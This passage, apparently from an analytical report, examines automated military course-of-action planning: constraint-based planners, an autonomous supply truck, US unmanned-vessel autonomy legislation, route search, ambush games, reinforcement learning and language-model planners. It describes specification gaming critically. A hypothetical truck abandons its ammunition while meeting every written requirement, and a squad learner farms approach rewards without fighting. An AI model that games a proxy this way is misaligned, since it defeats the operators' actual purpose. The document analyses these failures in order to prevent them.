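According to *COA War Game*, a Marine Corps University training lesson, a plan that passes all five tests is then judged against a second set of criteria chosen by the commander, such as speed, limits on casualties or political considerations. According to a companion lesson, *COA Development*, the commander bases these criteria partly on "knowledge, expertise, experience, and judgment". They are used to rank the plans that the five tests have not eliminated. Planning software makes a similar distinction between constraints, which rule plans out, and objectives, which rank the rest.

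### From intent to constraints and objectives

A planning program needs a state, a set of allowed actions, hard constraints and objectives. The state is the set of facts the program uses to plan. For the truck, these include its position, the time, its fuel, the weight on each platform, the condition of roads and bridges, and the age of each piece of information. A fact missing from the state cannot affect the plan. If the state includes only the total weight of the load, for instance, the program cannot apply a rule about ammunition.

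A truck's allowed actions might be to follow a mapped road, wait, set down a platform, ask the dispatcher or turn back. Leaving an action out also limits the system, because a truck whose software has no action for driving through a fence will never plan to do it.

A course of action is viable if the force could carry it out with the units, fuel and time it has, within the constraints given. A hard constraint eliminates any option that breaks it, however good the option is otherwise. Fuel and bridge limits are hard constraints, and so are rules of engagement. If an armed unmanned vehicle escorts the unarmed truck under rules that allow fire only in self-defence, the software must discard any plan in which the escort fires first to clear the track.

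Rules of engagement are much harder to encode than bridge limits. Whether a shot counts as self-defence depends on what the other side is doing or about to do. The system has to infer that, and the Tornado shootdown showed that the constraint is only as reliable as the inference.

Objectives are quantities to increase or reduce, such as the ammunition that arrives before dark or the risk to the truck. With the other parts in place, the planning problem is:

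choose the plan a in A(s) that maximises Σ wₖ fₖ(s, a), subject to gⱼ(s, a) ≤ 0 for every j

Here s is the state and A(s) is the set of plans possible with the allowed actions. Each fₖ scores a plan on one objective, and wₖ is the weight of that objective. Each gⱼ measures how far the plan exceeds a limit. For the bridge, g is the truck's weight minus 12 tonnes, so g is +1 with the full load, which breaks the constraint, and −1 with one platform left behind, which satisfies it.

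Many limits involve uncertainty. Suppose the southern road is expected to take 30 litres of fuel, with a standard deviation of 3 litres, and the truck has 34 litres above its reserve. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the probability that the fuel will be enough is about 91%. The route is acceptable if the required probability is 90%, but not if it is 95%. Even a physical constraint like fuel therefore depends on a judgement about acceptable risk, which somebody has to make before the truck leaves.

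### Which tests a computer can apply

Feasibility is the easiest of the five tests to compute. Checking a route against weight limits, fuel and time is arithmetic, and software can do it for thousands of routes while an officer checks one. The result still depends on the data. If a flood has damaged a bridge since its last survey, the software will approve a route over it even if the bridge can no longer carry the truck.

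Software can partly check whether a course of action is complete. It can confirm that every listed task has a unit, a time and a place, but it cannot easily detect a task that nobody listed. For example, a list that the staff drew up in the morning will not include collecting the abandoned water, because that became a task only when the truck left the water behind.

To judge whether plans are distinguishable, the designer has to choose a measure of how much they differ. The share of road that two routes have in common is simple to calculate but often misleading. Two tracks a kilometre apart share no road, but one machine gun on a hill between them may cover both. A better measure would compare what the plans assume, for example that the bridge is sound or that the enemy is to the east. The software would have to record those assumptions.

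Suitability and acceptability are hard to compute. To test suitability directly, the software would need to represent the operation's purpose and what would defeat it. In practice it checks a proxy, such as "arrives before 19:00 with at least half the load". For acceptability, a program can estimate the probability of losing the truck or the people near it, but whether the crossing is worth that loss depends on its value to the wider operation, which the order to the truck may not include. A commander can set a maximum acceptable risk in advance, and often should, but must then make the judgement earlier and with less information.

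In a late-1990s talk, *Deep Understanding of Courses of Action*, Cohen attributed this difficulty to computers' lack of shared understanding, but still thought they could understand courses of action well enough to assist a staff. Language models now interpret a written intent far better, but their interpretation still has to be turned into a stand-in that other software can check a plan against, and that stand-in can be wrong.

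### A plan that meets every requirement and fails

Consider an officer who knows that half a load before dark is better than a full load at dawn, and who writes these requirements for the truck:

- Reach the company before 19:00.
- Deliver at least half the load by weight.
- Stay within the limits on fuel and bridges.
- Among the plans that do this, choose the one with the least risk to the truck on the way.

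The southern road is too slow, so the software chooses the farm track. The truck has to leave one platform behind to cross the bridge. Each platform holds exactly half the load, so leaving either one satisfies the second requirement. The risk score treats ammunition as hazardous cargo, so the trip scores as safer without it. The truck therefore sets the ammunition down beside the tree and reaches the company at 18:30 with two tonnes of water.

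The company now has plenty of water but too little ammunition. The plan has also left two tonnes of ammunition next to a tree that somebody may have cut down to stop the truck. Yet nothing malfunctioned. The truck's picture of the road was accurate, the plan was viable, and the software correctly found the lowest-risk option. The plan would pass an automatic check against the written requirements.

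AI researchers call this kind of result specification gaming, although the software was not trying to exploit anything. "Half the load by weight" was a reasonable stand-in for the commander's purpose as long as every half contained some ammunition, which was no longer certain once the truck could separate the two kinds of cargo. The officer probably did not think of that, because no human driver who knew about the coming night would have left the ammunition behind. A dispatcher would also have caught the error if the screen had shown which platform was staying behind, but a summary reading "50% of load, 18:30, low risk" would have concealed it.

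Explicit limits, such as "deliver at least 1.5 tonnes of ammunition" and "never leave ammunition unattended", are easy to check and would have prevented this failure. But they prevent only failures that somebody has foreseen, and each new limit removes options. If the officer also forbids leaving any cargo unattended, the truck cannot cross the bridge and no plan meets the deadline. The requirements must then state which limit to relax, or the truck must stop and report that it has no viable plan.

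Asking for clarification is a better way to handle failures that nobody foresaw. The software can compare its options under several readings of the intent and ask when the readings favour different options. If "half the load" might mean either half the total weight or half of the ammunition and half of the water, the plan to deliver only water satisfies the first reading but not the second, and a one-line question would resolve the ambiguity. But someone or something has to supply the second reading, because software with only one interpretation can't detect the ambiguity. The dispatcher also has to be reachable, and will soon answer carelessly if the truck asks about everything.

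A third remedy is to replace exact weights with ranges. A commander may not know exactly how many tonnes of water a tonne of ammunition is worth, but may be confident that tonight the answer is between three and ten. If one plan is best across the whole range, the software can proceed. Otherwise, it should show the commander the alternatives. Ranges avoid false precision, but they do not help when an objective is missing, as it was here, where the requirements counted total weight without distinguishing ammunition from water.

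Weighting is also easy to get wrong by hand. In 2016 the US Army changed its staff manual, *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014), partly to correct errors in how to weight evaluation criteria. An officer who applies a faulty method to three options can see that the result looks odd, but the error is harder to notice when software applies the method to thousands of options and returns only the winner.

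A plan must still be compared with its purpose, but together these remedies leave fewer cases in which the machine makes that comparison alone. For the truck, requiring approval before it abandons cargo is probably the most valuable measure, and it is also the easiest.

### What a requirement has to state

Orders for one supply run can be informal because people will correct them during the run. The engineers who build the truck need requirements that hold for every run. "Deliver supplies safely in contested conditions" is useless as a requirement because nobody could devise a test that a truck would clearly fail. A usable requirement specifies the operating envelope, which decisions the truck may make, what it does when communications fail, when it hands control back to a person, and what records it keeps.

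The truck's operating envelope might include mapped roads and tracks, slopes of up to 15%, and darkness and rain but not snow. The truck needs a way to detect when any of these conditions no longer holds. It can measure a slope but not the strength of a bridge it is approaching, so the requirement needs a rule for old information, such as treating a bridge's weight limit as unknown if nobody has inspected it since the last flood.

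Within that envelope, the engineers need to list the decisions the truck may make alone. It might be free to choose among mapped roads and wait up to 20 minutes, but need a dispatcher's approval before unloading cargo. The list should also identify decisions the designers want people always to make, such as whether to fire the escort vehicle's weapons.

When the truck loses communications, both stopping and continuing carry risks. If it always stops, an enemy with a jammer can stop every truck on the road. If it continues, it may complete a mission that the commander has cancelled. One workable compromise is for the truck to continue with a task that someone has already approved until a set time, then drive to a named safe place. An armed vehicle's permission to use force may have to expire well before its permission to move.

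For the truck to hand a decision back to a person, engineers have to specify what triggers the request, who receives it, what that person will see, how long they will have to respond, and what the truck does if nobody answers. The Patriot crew in the Tornado case had the formal power to decide, but too little time and information to use it well.

Finally, the records have to let an investigator reconstruct the decision. A log of the truck's route would show only that it reached the company on time. To explain the missing ammunition, an investigator would also need a record of the option the software rejected, the two risk scores, the version of the requirements in force and any human approvals. Whether the law should require armed forces to keep such records is a separate dispute.

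### Autonomy levels and requirements by function

Engineers have often tried to summarise all this as a level of autonomy. The best-known military scale comes from Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), a framework developed in the 2000s by a working group led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). ALFUS rates a system on the complexity of its missions, the difficulty of its environment and its independence from human help. Its summary scale runs from 0 (remote control) to 10 (full autonomy).

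A scale like ALFUS gives buyers and engineers a common vocabulary. Its three axes are a reminder that a vehicle needs little autonomy to drive unaided across an empty car park, because the task and surroundings are simple. ALFUS also allows the same machine to have different levels of autonomy in different contexts.

Writing a single level of autonomy into a contract causes problems. A truck that handles simple deliveries in a city under fire and one that plans elaborate convoys on an empty test range could receive similar overall scores, although neither could do the other's job. The supply truck's independence also varies by decision. It chooses its roads alone, needs approval to leave cargo, and has no authority over the escort's gun, so an average level would not describe any of the three. In 2012 the Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon to abandon the debate over levels of autonomy.

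Writing requirements for each function avoids averaging across functions. The requirements can state separately what the system must do when it navigates, avoids collisions, loses an engine or receives a new task. The American Bureau of Shipping, which sets technical standards for ships and checks vessels against them, has taken this approach to unmanned surface vessels. Schuler (2026), in *ABS Rolls Out Classification Requirements for Unmanned Surface Vessels*, reports that the new rules for vessels under 500 gross tons set safety objectives and functional requirements for structures, machinery, autonomous and remote control, and safe fallback arrangements.

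This method also has a weakness, because functions interact. The truck's navigation function chose a good road and its cargo function kept it under the bridge limit, but together they left the company without ammunition. A list of functional requirements therefore needs at least one requirement for the mission as a whole. The list is still a better basis than a level for buying and testing a system, because a failed test identifies a function to fix. A level is better kept for rough comparisons.

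### The requirement for unmanned surface vessels

The US Navy ordered 30 medium-sized vessels of this kind in September 2026, according to *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships To Finally Advance Its 'Medium' Uncrewed Vessel Ambitions* (Trevithick, 2026). Congress has been writing a requirement for their autonomy into the annual defence bill. On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the fiscal 2027 text, a compromise negotiated from separate Senate and House bills. That text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), lists Section 226 as "Operational autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels".

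The House's own bill had a section with the same title as Section 226. It first appeared as Section 219 of a May draft, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. By June it was Section 222 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), with the same wording. Negotiators can change a section's wording and keep its heading, so the House version is evidence of what Congress was considering in the summer, not of Section 226's final terms.

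That text would give the Secretary of the Navy 180 days from enactment to ensure that the vessels are "capable of autonomous operation" in two conditions. One is when communications are "denied, degraded, intermittent, or limited", and the other is when positioning, navigation and timing signals, such as GPS, are degraded or unavailable. Within 270 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to brief Congress on what the vessels can do. Measured against the five parts of a usable requirement, the House text leaves a good deal open:

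| Part of the requirement | In the House text | For the Navy to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Operating envelope | Loss of communications or navigation signals | For how long, and in what weather and traffic |
| Permitted decisions | "Preauthorized mission tasks", within defined behaviours and safety constraints | Which tasks, and whether they include the use of weapons |
| Communications failure | Adapt, recover, take a new task or end the mission, within preset parameters | Which of these to do, and when |
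| Handing back to a person | No provision | What triggers it, and who takes over |
| Records | No provision for the vessel's own records | What the vessel must log |

The entries on permitted decisions and communications failure are also weaker than they look, because they are only topics for the briefing. The Secretary would have to explain how well the vessels can do these things, but the text sets no standard for them to meet. It also does not define "autonomous operation", so the term arguably covers both a boat that loses its link and holds its position until the link returns and one that goes on to complete an attack.

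The House text calls for action and a briefing but does not require a certificate, although Defense One's *House lawmakers want the Navy to deploy drone boats faster* (2026) describes the provision as making the Navy certify that its drone boats can work in these conditions. Section 1015 of the May draft does require a certificate. Under that section, the Navy could not accept an unmanned surface vessel until the Secretary had certified in writing that the Navy or Marine Corps had worked out how to operate and employ such vessels in at least one combat function, such as logistics or maritime strike. This condition is sensible because nobody can set a vessel's operating envelope without knowing its job.

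Keeping the statute general is defensible. The House text covers every unmanned surface vessel that the Navy or Marine Corps uses or plans to buy. Some are no more than 50 feet long. Others will be about the size of a large patrol craft and may carry weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026). A detailed rule that suited the small boats would probably not suit the large ones, and engineers can revise a specification much faster than Congress can amend a law.

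When a rule sets a general goal, somebody still needs to check the details that others fill in. The shipping bureau's rules are also goal-based, but a vessel must satisfy an outside examiner to get a certificate. Congress has previously used a firmer method than a briefing. Section 233 of the previous year's defence act restricts funding for certain Navy autonomy software. According to the summary in the AGORA database of AI laws, under *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 233*, it requires an assessment that the program's capabilities at least match industry standards. The head of the Navy must also validate to Congress that the program meets the service's operational needs.

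## Generating options by search, simulation and game theory

A program can judge plans using constraints and objectives, but it also needs a way to produce them. The oldest methods use search, in which the software builds many candidate plans, predicts how each would turn out and keeps those that score best. Route planning is the simplest case.

### Routes with competing objectives

A route planner treats the road network as a graph, in which junctions are points and each road between them has a weight, such as minutes of driving. Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard shortest-path method, works outwards from the start. It repeatedly takes the nearest unprocessed junction, checks whether going through it gives a route of lower total weight to each neighbouring junction, and keeps only the best route found so far to each. The A* algorithm adds an estimate of the distance still to go, so it explores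 fewer roads that lead the wrong way. Both methods find the route with the lowest total weight, provided that no weight is negative and the A* estimate is never too high. Both return only one route, because they discard the alternatives as they go.

A single answer is fine when only one quantity matters, but *Course of Action (COA) Generation for Robotic Military Ground Vehicles* (Jane, Ferrying and colleagues, 2025) points out that military routes involve several at once, including energy, time and the chance of detection. The paper therefore uses a genetic algorithm, which scores a population of candidate routes, combines parts of the good ones, makes small random changes and drops the worst. This produces thousands of options for a ground vehicle, some better on energy and others on time or detection. A genetic algorithm can find the best trade-offs given enough time and computing power,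 but it isn't guaranteed to find them when time is short.

Suppose that on another night the supply truck has three routes to the company:

| Route | Time | Risk of losing the truck |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 minutes | 20% |
| B | 55 minutes | 8% |
| C | 60 minutes | 10% |

B is both faster and safer than C, so nobody should choose C. In multi-objective planning, B dominates C, meaning it is no worse on any objective and better on at least one. The options that no other option dominates, here A and B, form the Pareto front. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Planning in Stochastic Environments* (2026) applies dominance to the risk of breaking a safety constraint and the expected cost of a trip.

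The choice between A and B depends on how much the truck is worth. Let L be the number of minutes of delay that would be as bad as losing the truck. The expected loss, in minutes, is then 40 + 0.20L on route A and 55 + 0.08L on route B. A saves 15 minutes but adds 12 percentage points of risk, so it is better when L is below 15/0.12, or 125 minutes, and B is better above that. The choice also depends on the risk estimates, which are usually rough. If the true risk on A is 14%, the switching point moves to 250 minutes.

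Less obviously, adding up weighted scores can exclude a useful option whatever the weights. Suppose a fourth route, D, takes 50 minutes at 15% risk. Nothing dominates it, since it is faster than B and safer than A. Yet no value of L gives D the best score, because it beats A only when L is above 200 minutes and B only when L is below about 71. A dispatcher who needs the truck there within 50 minutes would still want D.

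The remedy is to put a limit on one objective and optimise the other. Soares and Grilo (2025), in *ARGUS*, describe a planner for unmanned ground vehicles that can do this. A commander can ask for the fastest route under a risk ceiling, the safest route within a time limit, or a weighted balance. For one trip across a Portuguese military training area, the planner gave these results:

| Request | Distance | Time | Probability of survival |
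|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 4.45 km | 19 min 44 s | 0.00% |
| Safest within 30 minutes | 6.62 km | 29 min 59 s | 2.29% |
| Safest within 40 minutes | 8.64 km | 39 min 59 s | 12.06% |
| Safest route | 13.17 km | 132 min 41 s | 36.27% |

The last column is better read as a score than as a forecast. ARGUS divides the map into small squares and multiplies the chances of surviving each one as if they were independent, so a finer grid would count more chances of detection on the same road. It uses the logarithms of these chances so that risk adds up along a route. In their replanning results, Soares and Grilo list a total log-risk of 20.28 beside a survival probability of 36.3%, which agree only if one first divides the log-risk by 20. Without that division, even the safest route would have almost no chance of success, though the ranking of the routes would be the same.

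Soares and Grilo first tried to compute the whole Pareto front, but this took too long on a map of more than 46,000 points. Their own algorithm finds one route per request, so a commander who wants several options must make several requests. It drops any partial route that can no longer meet the deadline or beat the best route so far, and in the largest tests it took between about 1 and 22 seconds on average. Routes can still miss their deadlines after replanning. When new threats appeared partway, the repaired version of the 30-minute route took 45 minutes because the settings let the software accept a longer route for lower risk. In a Portuguese Army exercise, the researchers loaded an ARGUS route into the control software of a real vehicle, which confirmed that the file formats match but did not test the risk figures.

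### Placing a battalion

For a larger force, a plan's result depends on combat as well as roads, so the planner has to simulate the fighting. Schubert, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations*, do this for a mechanised battalion defending Rådmansö, near the Swedish city of Norrtälje, against 16 enemy platoons advancing west. They marked 14 likely places for fighting, which they call boxes, and measured the road distances between them. A plan assigns each defending platoon to a box. With 16 platoons to assign, there are 14¹⁶, or about 2.2 × 10¹⁸, possible plans. A computer that tested a million a second would need nearly 70,000 years to test them all.

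The search starts from 256 plans, which a statistical method spreads evenly across the possibilities. It creates about 40% of new plans by moving one platoon in an existing plan to another box, favoring high-scoring plans and nearby boxes. It creates the rest with a genetic algorithm, which usually takes two good plans and copies each platoon's box from one of them at random. The search runs each new plan through the simulator, adds it to the pool and removes the worst plan. It stops when 17 consecutive rounds of 12 new plans have added nothing to the best 40. With ten platoons, it tests about 4,500 plans.

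In the simulator, the defending platoons drive to their boxes at 30 km/h while the enemy platoons follow preset routes. If a defender runs into the enemy on the way, the simulator deletes the defender and penalises the plan heavily. When both sides are in a box, the simulator looks up their losses in tables from a US Army school, based on the ratio of strengths and how well each side has prepared. At equal strength, for example, a defender in a prepared position loses 15% and the attacker 40%, but if the defender's position is hasty, both lose 25%. The simulator repeats the exchange until one side falls to 30% of its strength and drops out. If the defenders win, it tries several new positions for the survivors and follows the best one.

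Each plan then gets a score, and lower is better. Leaving out constants, the score is:

1.1R − 0.2B

Here R is the strength of the enemy force that gets through and B is the remaining strength of the defenders. The two weights favour losing as many as 5.5 units of the defenders' strength to stop one more unit of enemy strength. This is a harsh trade that may be right on the last defensible line before a city but wrong in a delaying action. Schubert and colleagues count any score below zero as a victory, although the score can also be negative when a small enemy force breaks through.

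Seven platoons were enough to stop the 16 attackers. The best plan put one infantry platoon forward in box 8 to delay the enemy, five in box 12 for the main battle and a tank platoon in box 14. A search with ten platoons took about 456 seconds on 12 processor cores, which is fast enough to repeat as a battle develops.

Many of the best plans looked alike, so a list of the top ten would have given a commander little choice. Schubert and colleagues therefore group plans with similar positions and scores and show the best one from each group. With seven platoons, the search produced 51 groups, and only two contained a winning plan. A commander would want to know this because it means the defence leaves little room for error.

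The seven-platoon result holds only against this enemy. The simulator ignores terrain and weather, and the enemy platoons keep to their routes regardless of how the fighting goes, whereas a real commander who found five platoons in box 12 would look for a way around it.

### Opponents who adapt

A planner can allow for an enemy's choices by testing each plan against several enemy plans. *FOX-GA* (Hayes and Schlabach, 1998) did this for a brigade attack, running each candidate against six scripted enemy plans and averaging the results. Using six enemy plans is much better than using one, but an average is the wrong measure if the enemy can choose among them. For example, one plan might score 90 against five of the enemy's options and 0 against the sixth, while another scores 70 against all six. The first plan has the higher average, 75, but an enemy who guesses it will pick the sixth option.

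Sometimes every fixed plan has such a weakness. If the truck takes route B every night because B is safest, the enemy can learn to wait on route B, and the 8% estimate no longer holds. Boidot, Marzuoli and Feron (2014), in *A Complete framework for ambush avoidance in realistic environments*, treat this as a game. A convoy chooses a route and an opponent chooses where to set one ambush, each without seeing the other's choice. The convoy's best strategy is to choose at random, with probabilities that make the opponent's best ambush as unrewarding as possible:

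choose the probabilities p to minimise the largest value of pᵢαᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the convoy passes place i, and αᵢ is the loss from an ambush there. Suppose an ambush would cause three casualties on a forest road and one on an open road. A convoy that always takes the open road suffers one casualty per trip once the opponent notices the pattern. If it takes the open road three times in four and the forest road otherwise, the expected loss is 0.75 casualties per trip wherever the opponent waits (0.75 × 1 on the open road or 0.25 × 3 in the forest).

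An opponent who watches many trips may work out these probabilities but still won't know which road the next convoy will take. In one test by Boidot and colleagues, an ambush could cover a seventh of the ground between the start and the destination, and the convoy's expected loss approached a seventh of what it would be on a predictable route. The method assumes that both sides know how much the convoy would lose in an ambush at each place. It also deliberately sends some convoys down the more dangerous road, which an officer may find hard to justify after an ambush there.

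Larger forces have too many possible plans to list. The double-oracle method starts with a few plans for each side and finds an equilibrium of that small game, a pair of strategies where neither side would gain by changing only its own. It then searches for each side's best reply to the other's strategy, adds the replies to the game and repeats. *CyGym* (2025) uses a version of this loop for defending computer networks. According to *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026), the loop ends after a finite number of steps if every best reply is exact. With approximate replies, which large problems usually require, it reaches only an approximate equilibrium.

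Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, test a much simpler kind of opponent. Their benchmark, COA-Bench, has 50 invented scenarios of five types, including maritime interdiction and humanitarian evacuation. In the main test, one side, Blue, has a fixed plan and the other side, Red, generates a response. A plan consists of an objective, the forces assigned, a chain of actions and sometimes a conditional branch. Its quality is:

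q = 0.5 × effectiveness − 0.3 × cost − 0.2 × risk

Blue's advantage is (q for Blue − q for Red + 2)/4, so a value of 0.5 means that the two plans are equally good. A separate, simplified combat model decides who wins. The baseline is a Red side that draws one plan at random:

| How Red chooses its plan | Blue's advantage | Blue's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One random plan | 0.516 | 92% |
| The highest-quality plan of eight | 0.485 | 82% |
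| The best mix of quality and fit with doctrine | 0.488 | 80% |

With 16 candidates to choose from, Red cut Blue's advantage further, to 0.479. Vidra and colleagues rightly conclude that a plan may look strong against one response and weaker against several, which is a good reason to test plans against many responses. However, their Red side does not adapt to Blue. The benchmark calculates each plan's quality separately, so the best Red plan is the same whatever Blue does, and Blue's advantage falls only because Red takes the best of more random draws. In the ambush game, by contrast, the best ambush depends on the convoy's route. Vidra and colleagues do not claim to have found an equilibrium, and they call their benchmark synthetic and preliminary.

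Vidra and colleagues also tried changing how Blue plans. Five software agents with different specialities, such as intelligence and supply, each proposed a plan. Other agents generated Red's replies, and an adjudicator revised the two best proposals before choosing one. This raised Blue's advantage to 0.509, with a win rate of 82%. They compare this with the fixed plan's 0.485, but the fixed plan faced eight Red candidates and the new plans only four each. Against four, the fixed plan scored 0.490, so the gain is 0.019 rather than 0.024. The revisions did not measurably reduce the pressure from Red's strongest reply.

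The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, runs a programme called *Constructive Machine Learning Battles with Adversary Tactics*, which is meant to produce models of enemy brigades that adapt to what US forces do in a simulation.

### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning replaces explicit search with practice. A program acts in a simulator, receives rewards for good results and gradually changes its behaviour to get more of them. Programs trained this way have outplayed the best humans at several games.

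*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026), a study from West Point, tested reinforcement learning on a far smaller problem than a battalion's. A squad of about ten soldiers had to destroy an enemy squad of similar size in a mock village. Training had to finish within six hours on one desktop computer, because small units often have only a few hours to plan. All five versions finished in under four hours, and their rewards levelled off, which normally suggests that learning has worked. But none learned to accomplish the mission, and four of the five averaged no enemy kills at all.

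Corbett thinks that training settled too early on mediocre routes. A more specific cause may lie in the reward table. The squad earned 5 points for destroying the enemy squad and 0.45 for each enemy soldier. It also earned 0.002 for every step that brought it closer, for up to 5,000 steps. A slow approach could earn as much as 10 points, while killing all ten enemies earned 9.5 and ended the exercise. Even walking back and forth earned points, since a step away lost only 0.0008. One version averaged 8.2 points without killing anybody. The table lists no other way to score, so that version must have earned its points by walking towards the enemy, which is the same kind of failure as the truck that delivered only water.

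To fix this, Corbett proposes giving the software the squad leader's own plan as an example to improve on. This is sensible, since a human plan at least aims at the mission, but Corbett has not yet tested it. The simulator would still be too simple for many real plans, because its soldiers cannot take cover in buildings or call for artillery.

Another approach is to make the problem smaller. Harradon, Golan and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Driven Course of Action Generation Using Neuro-symbolic Methods*, define a small planning language that groups raw moves into meaningful actions, and train a neural network to choose among them. The method is called "neuro-symbolic" because it combines learned networks with explicit symbols. They tested it in the strategy video game StarCraft II, which they had extended with naval and support forces. An approximate model ran about 10,000 times faster than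 real time. The resulting plans are also easier for people to read. However, the network cannot discover a manoeuvre that the planning language cannot express.

### One architecture for the whole planning process

A headquarters needs all these parts to work together, from reading an order to recommending a plan. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, set out a design that follows the steps of military doctrine:

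| Stage | Proposed method | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Mission analysis | A language model extracts tasks and purpose from the written order | Mission statement and constraints |
| Terrain and weather | Software separates roads, rivers and high ground into map layers | Map of the area of operations |
| Enemy situation | A generative model fits the enemy's usual formations to the ground and to sightings | Map of observed and estimated enemy units |
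| Enemy plans | A model trained on enemy doctrine generates and ranks options | Most likely enemy course of action |
| Own plans | Software combines the mission, the maps and the available forces | Several courses of action |
| War-gaming | A simulation plays each option against the likeliest enemy plan | Chances of success and expected losses |
| Selection | Software compares the results and explains the differences | A recommendation for the commander |

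Park and colleagues, who work in defence research and at a university in South Korea, describe this system but did not build it. They provide diagrams, a review of suitable techniques and a simplified example of a battalion securing a hill and a road. They report no experiments and leave validation to future work. They argue that software should support commanders and that final authority must stay with people.

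Even as a proposal, the design shows how an error in one stage would affect the next. Errors in the enemy map are probably the most dangerous. The map marks observed units with solid lines and estimated units with dashed ones, so an officer can easily tell them apart. But a war-game has to give every unit a specific position. Unless the designers carry the uncertainty forward, the war-game will treat an artillery battery whose presence the software has only estimated the same as one that a drone has filmed. Park and colleagues also suggest using the same model to generate plans for both sides. This would save work, but the simulated enemy would have the same blind spots as the planner.

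They are too optimistic about search. They write that, given good data, current AI is advanced enough to "generate all possible CoA options". But the Swedish planner could test only a tiny fraction of its options, even though it only had to assign each platoon to one of 14 boxes.

### Weak simulators and near-copies

All these methods look for the plan that a simulator and a scoring rule rate highest, so a thorough search will also find plans that rate highly only because of errors in either one. In the loss table that Schubert and colleagues use, a prepared defender with twice the attacker's strength inflicts losses of 65%, but one with three times the attacker's strength inflicts only 30%. Adding troops is unlikely to halve the damage, but the search could keep a platoon out of a battle because of this error. Boidot and colleagues had a similar problem in the ambush game. Their scoring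 rule at first did not penalize distance, so some of the best strategies had the convoy drive in circles inside a low-risk area. Adding a term for the length of the route fixed this.

Better simulators are slow and take a lot of work to build. About 95% of the programming effort in FOX-GA went into its war-gaming component. Hayes and Schlabach still kept it coarse because they needed to test thousands of plans, and a detailed simulation could take several hours per battle. They argue that rough assessments were good enough, which is probably true for giving officers 10 to 20 ideas to examine. The argument is much weaker for a system that carries out the top-scoring plan without anyone examining it.

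A simple way to find some faults is to change an input that should affect the result and see whether the result changes. Vidra and colleagues tested a setting in their benchmark that described how a scenario was framed. The difference was exactly zero, which revealed that the setting had no effect on the plans. The same test would work on a bridge's weight limit or the enemy's strength.

A search tends to produce near-copies of whatever plan scores best. FOX-GA counters this by keeping plans with different arrangements of units, even if some of them score lower. Poddar, Esfahani and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Generation of Diverse Courses of Actions for Multi-Agent Operations*, describe a program that generates 20 plans at once for up to five vehicles or crews and 100 tasks, and scores the set partly on how much the plans differ in who does which task. Assigning the tasks took 25 to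 50 minutes. In one test, the final set was only about 10% more varied than the best random set.

DARPA is also looking for "genuinely diverse strategies" in a current project. In another programme, *SCEPTER*, it evaluates machine-generated strategies in simulators it trusts. A measure like Poddar's does not guarantee genuine diversity, because it counts two plans as different when they swap the tasks of identical drones, even though both plans fail if it is too windy for the drones to fly.

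A more informative test is to change the conditions and see which plans still work. When Poddar and colleagues slowed random links between tasks, the top plan stayed first until 20% of the links were 20% slower. A plan from the lower half of the ranking then overtook it, so lower-ranked plans are worth keeping. When they removed links, at least one of the 20 plans remained usable with up to 5% of the links gone. An enemy, however, would try to cut the link that most of the plans share rather than choose links at random.

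## Generating options with language models

A search program can plan only with what its designers have encoded. The Swedish battalion planner needed 14 marked boxes, a table of losses and a scoring formula before it could place a platoon. A language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to respond to prompts, needs much less preparation. It can turn an order, a page of doctrine and a list of units, all written in ordinary prose, into a plan.

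For the supply run, the dispatcher could paste in the battalion's order, a report that rain has softened the farm track, and a message that the company's machine guns are running low. The model might propose sending the ammunition ahead by the track and fetching the water later, even though nobody had written a rule about machine guns or wet soil. If the dispatcher replied that the enemy can see the culvert, the model could redraft the plan in seconds, whereas a route planner would need somebody to turn that remark into a risk figure for a stretch of road.

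This flexibility also allows a language model to write a fluent plan that is impossible to carry out. It may propose a road that is missing from the map, for example, which a route planner cannot do. Designers therefore pair the model with other software that checks its plans or runs them in a simulator.

### COA-GPT

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), an early demonstration from the US Army Research Laboratory, used GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's leading models. The program first gives the model standing instructions that describe its role as a commander's assistant, list the standard forms of manoeuvre, attack and defence, and set out a template for the answer. The instructions allow only two orders: move to a point and fight whatever is on the way, or attack a particular enemy unit. The program then adds the mission, describing the objective and the bridges in prose and listing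 every unit on both sides with its type and coordinates. A second version uses a model that can process images and also gives it a picture of the map.

The model returns its answer in JSON, a structured text format that other software can read. The answer contains a name for the plan, a summary of the strategy and one order for each friendly unit. The summary has to explain why the plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable, but this explanation does not test whether the plan is feasible. The fifth doctrinal requirement, completeness, means only that every unit has an order. The experiment could not test distinguishability either, because the prompt asked for one plan at a time.

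The test mission ran in a modified version of StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. The enemy's ground units defended fixed positions and its aircraft flew a fixed patrol. The friendly side earned 10 points for each of its units that crossed a bridge and for each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each of its own units that retreated over a bridge or was destroyed.

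Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version of the system and ran each plan ten times. They also tested two rounds of standard feedback. In the first, they told the model to send both friendly aircraft against the enemy's aircraft. In the second, they told it to post the scout at one bridge and split the other ground units between the two enemy artillery units.

Even without feedback, the text-only version scored higher on average than programs trained by reinforcement learning, one of which needed 112,000 simulated battles. With feedback, the best version came within 3.4% of the average score of a human expert playing with a mouse and keyboard.

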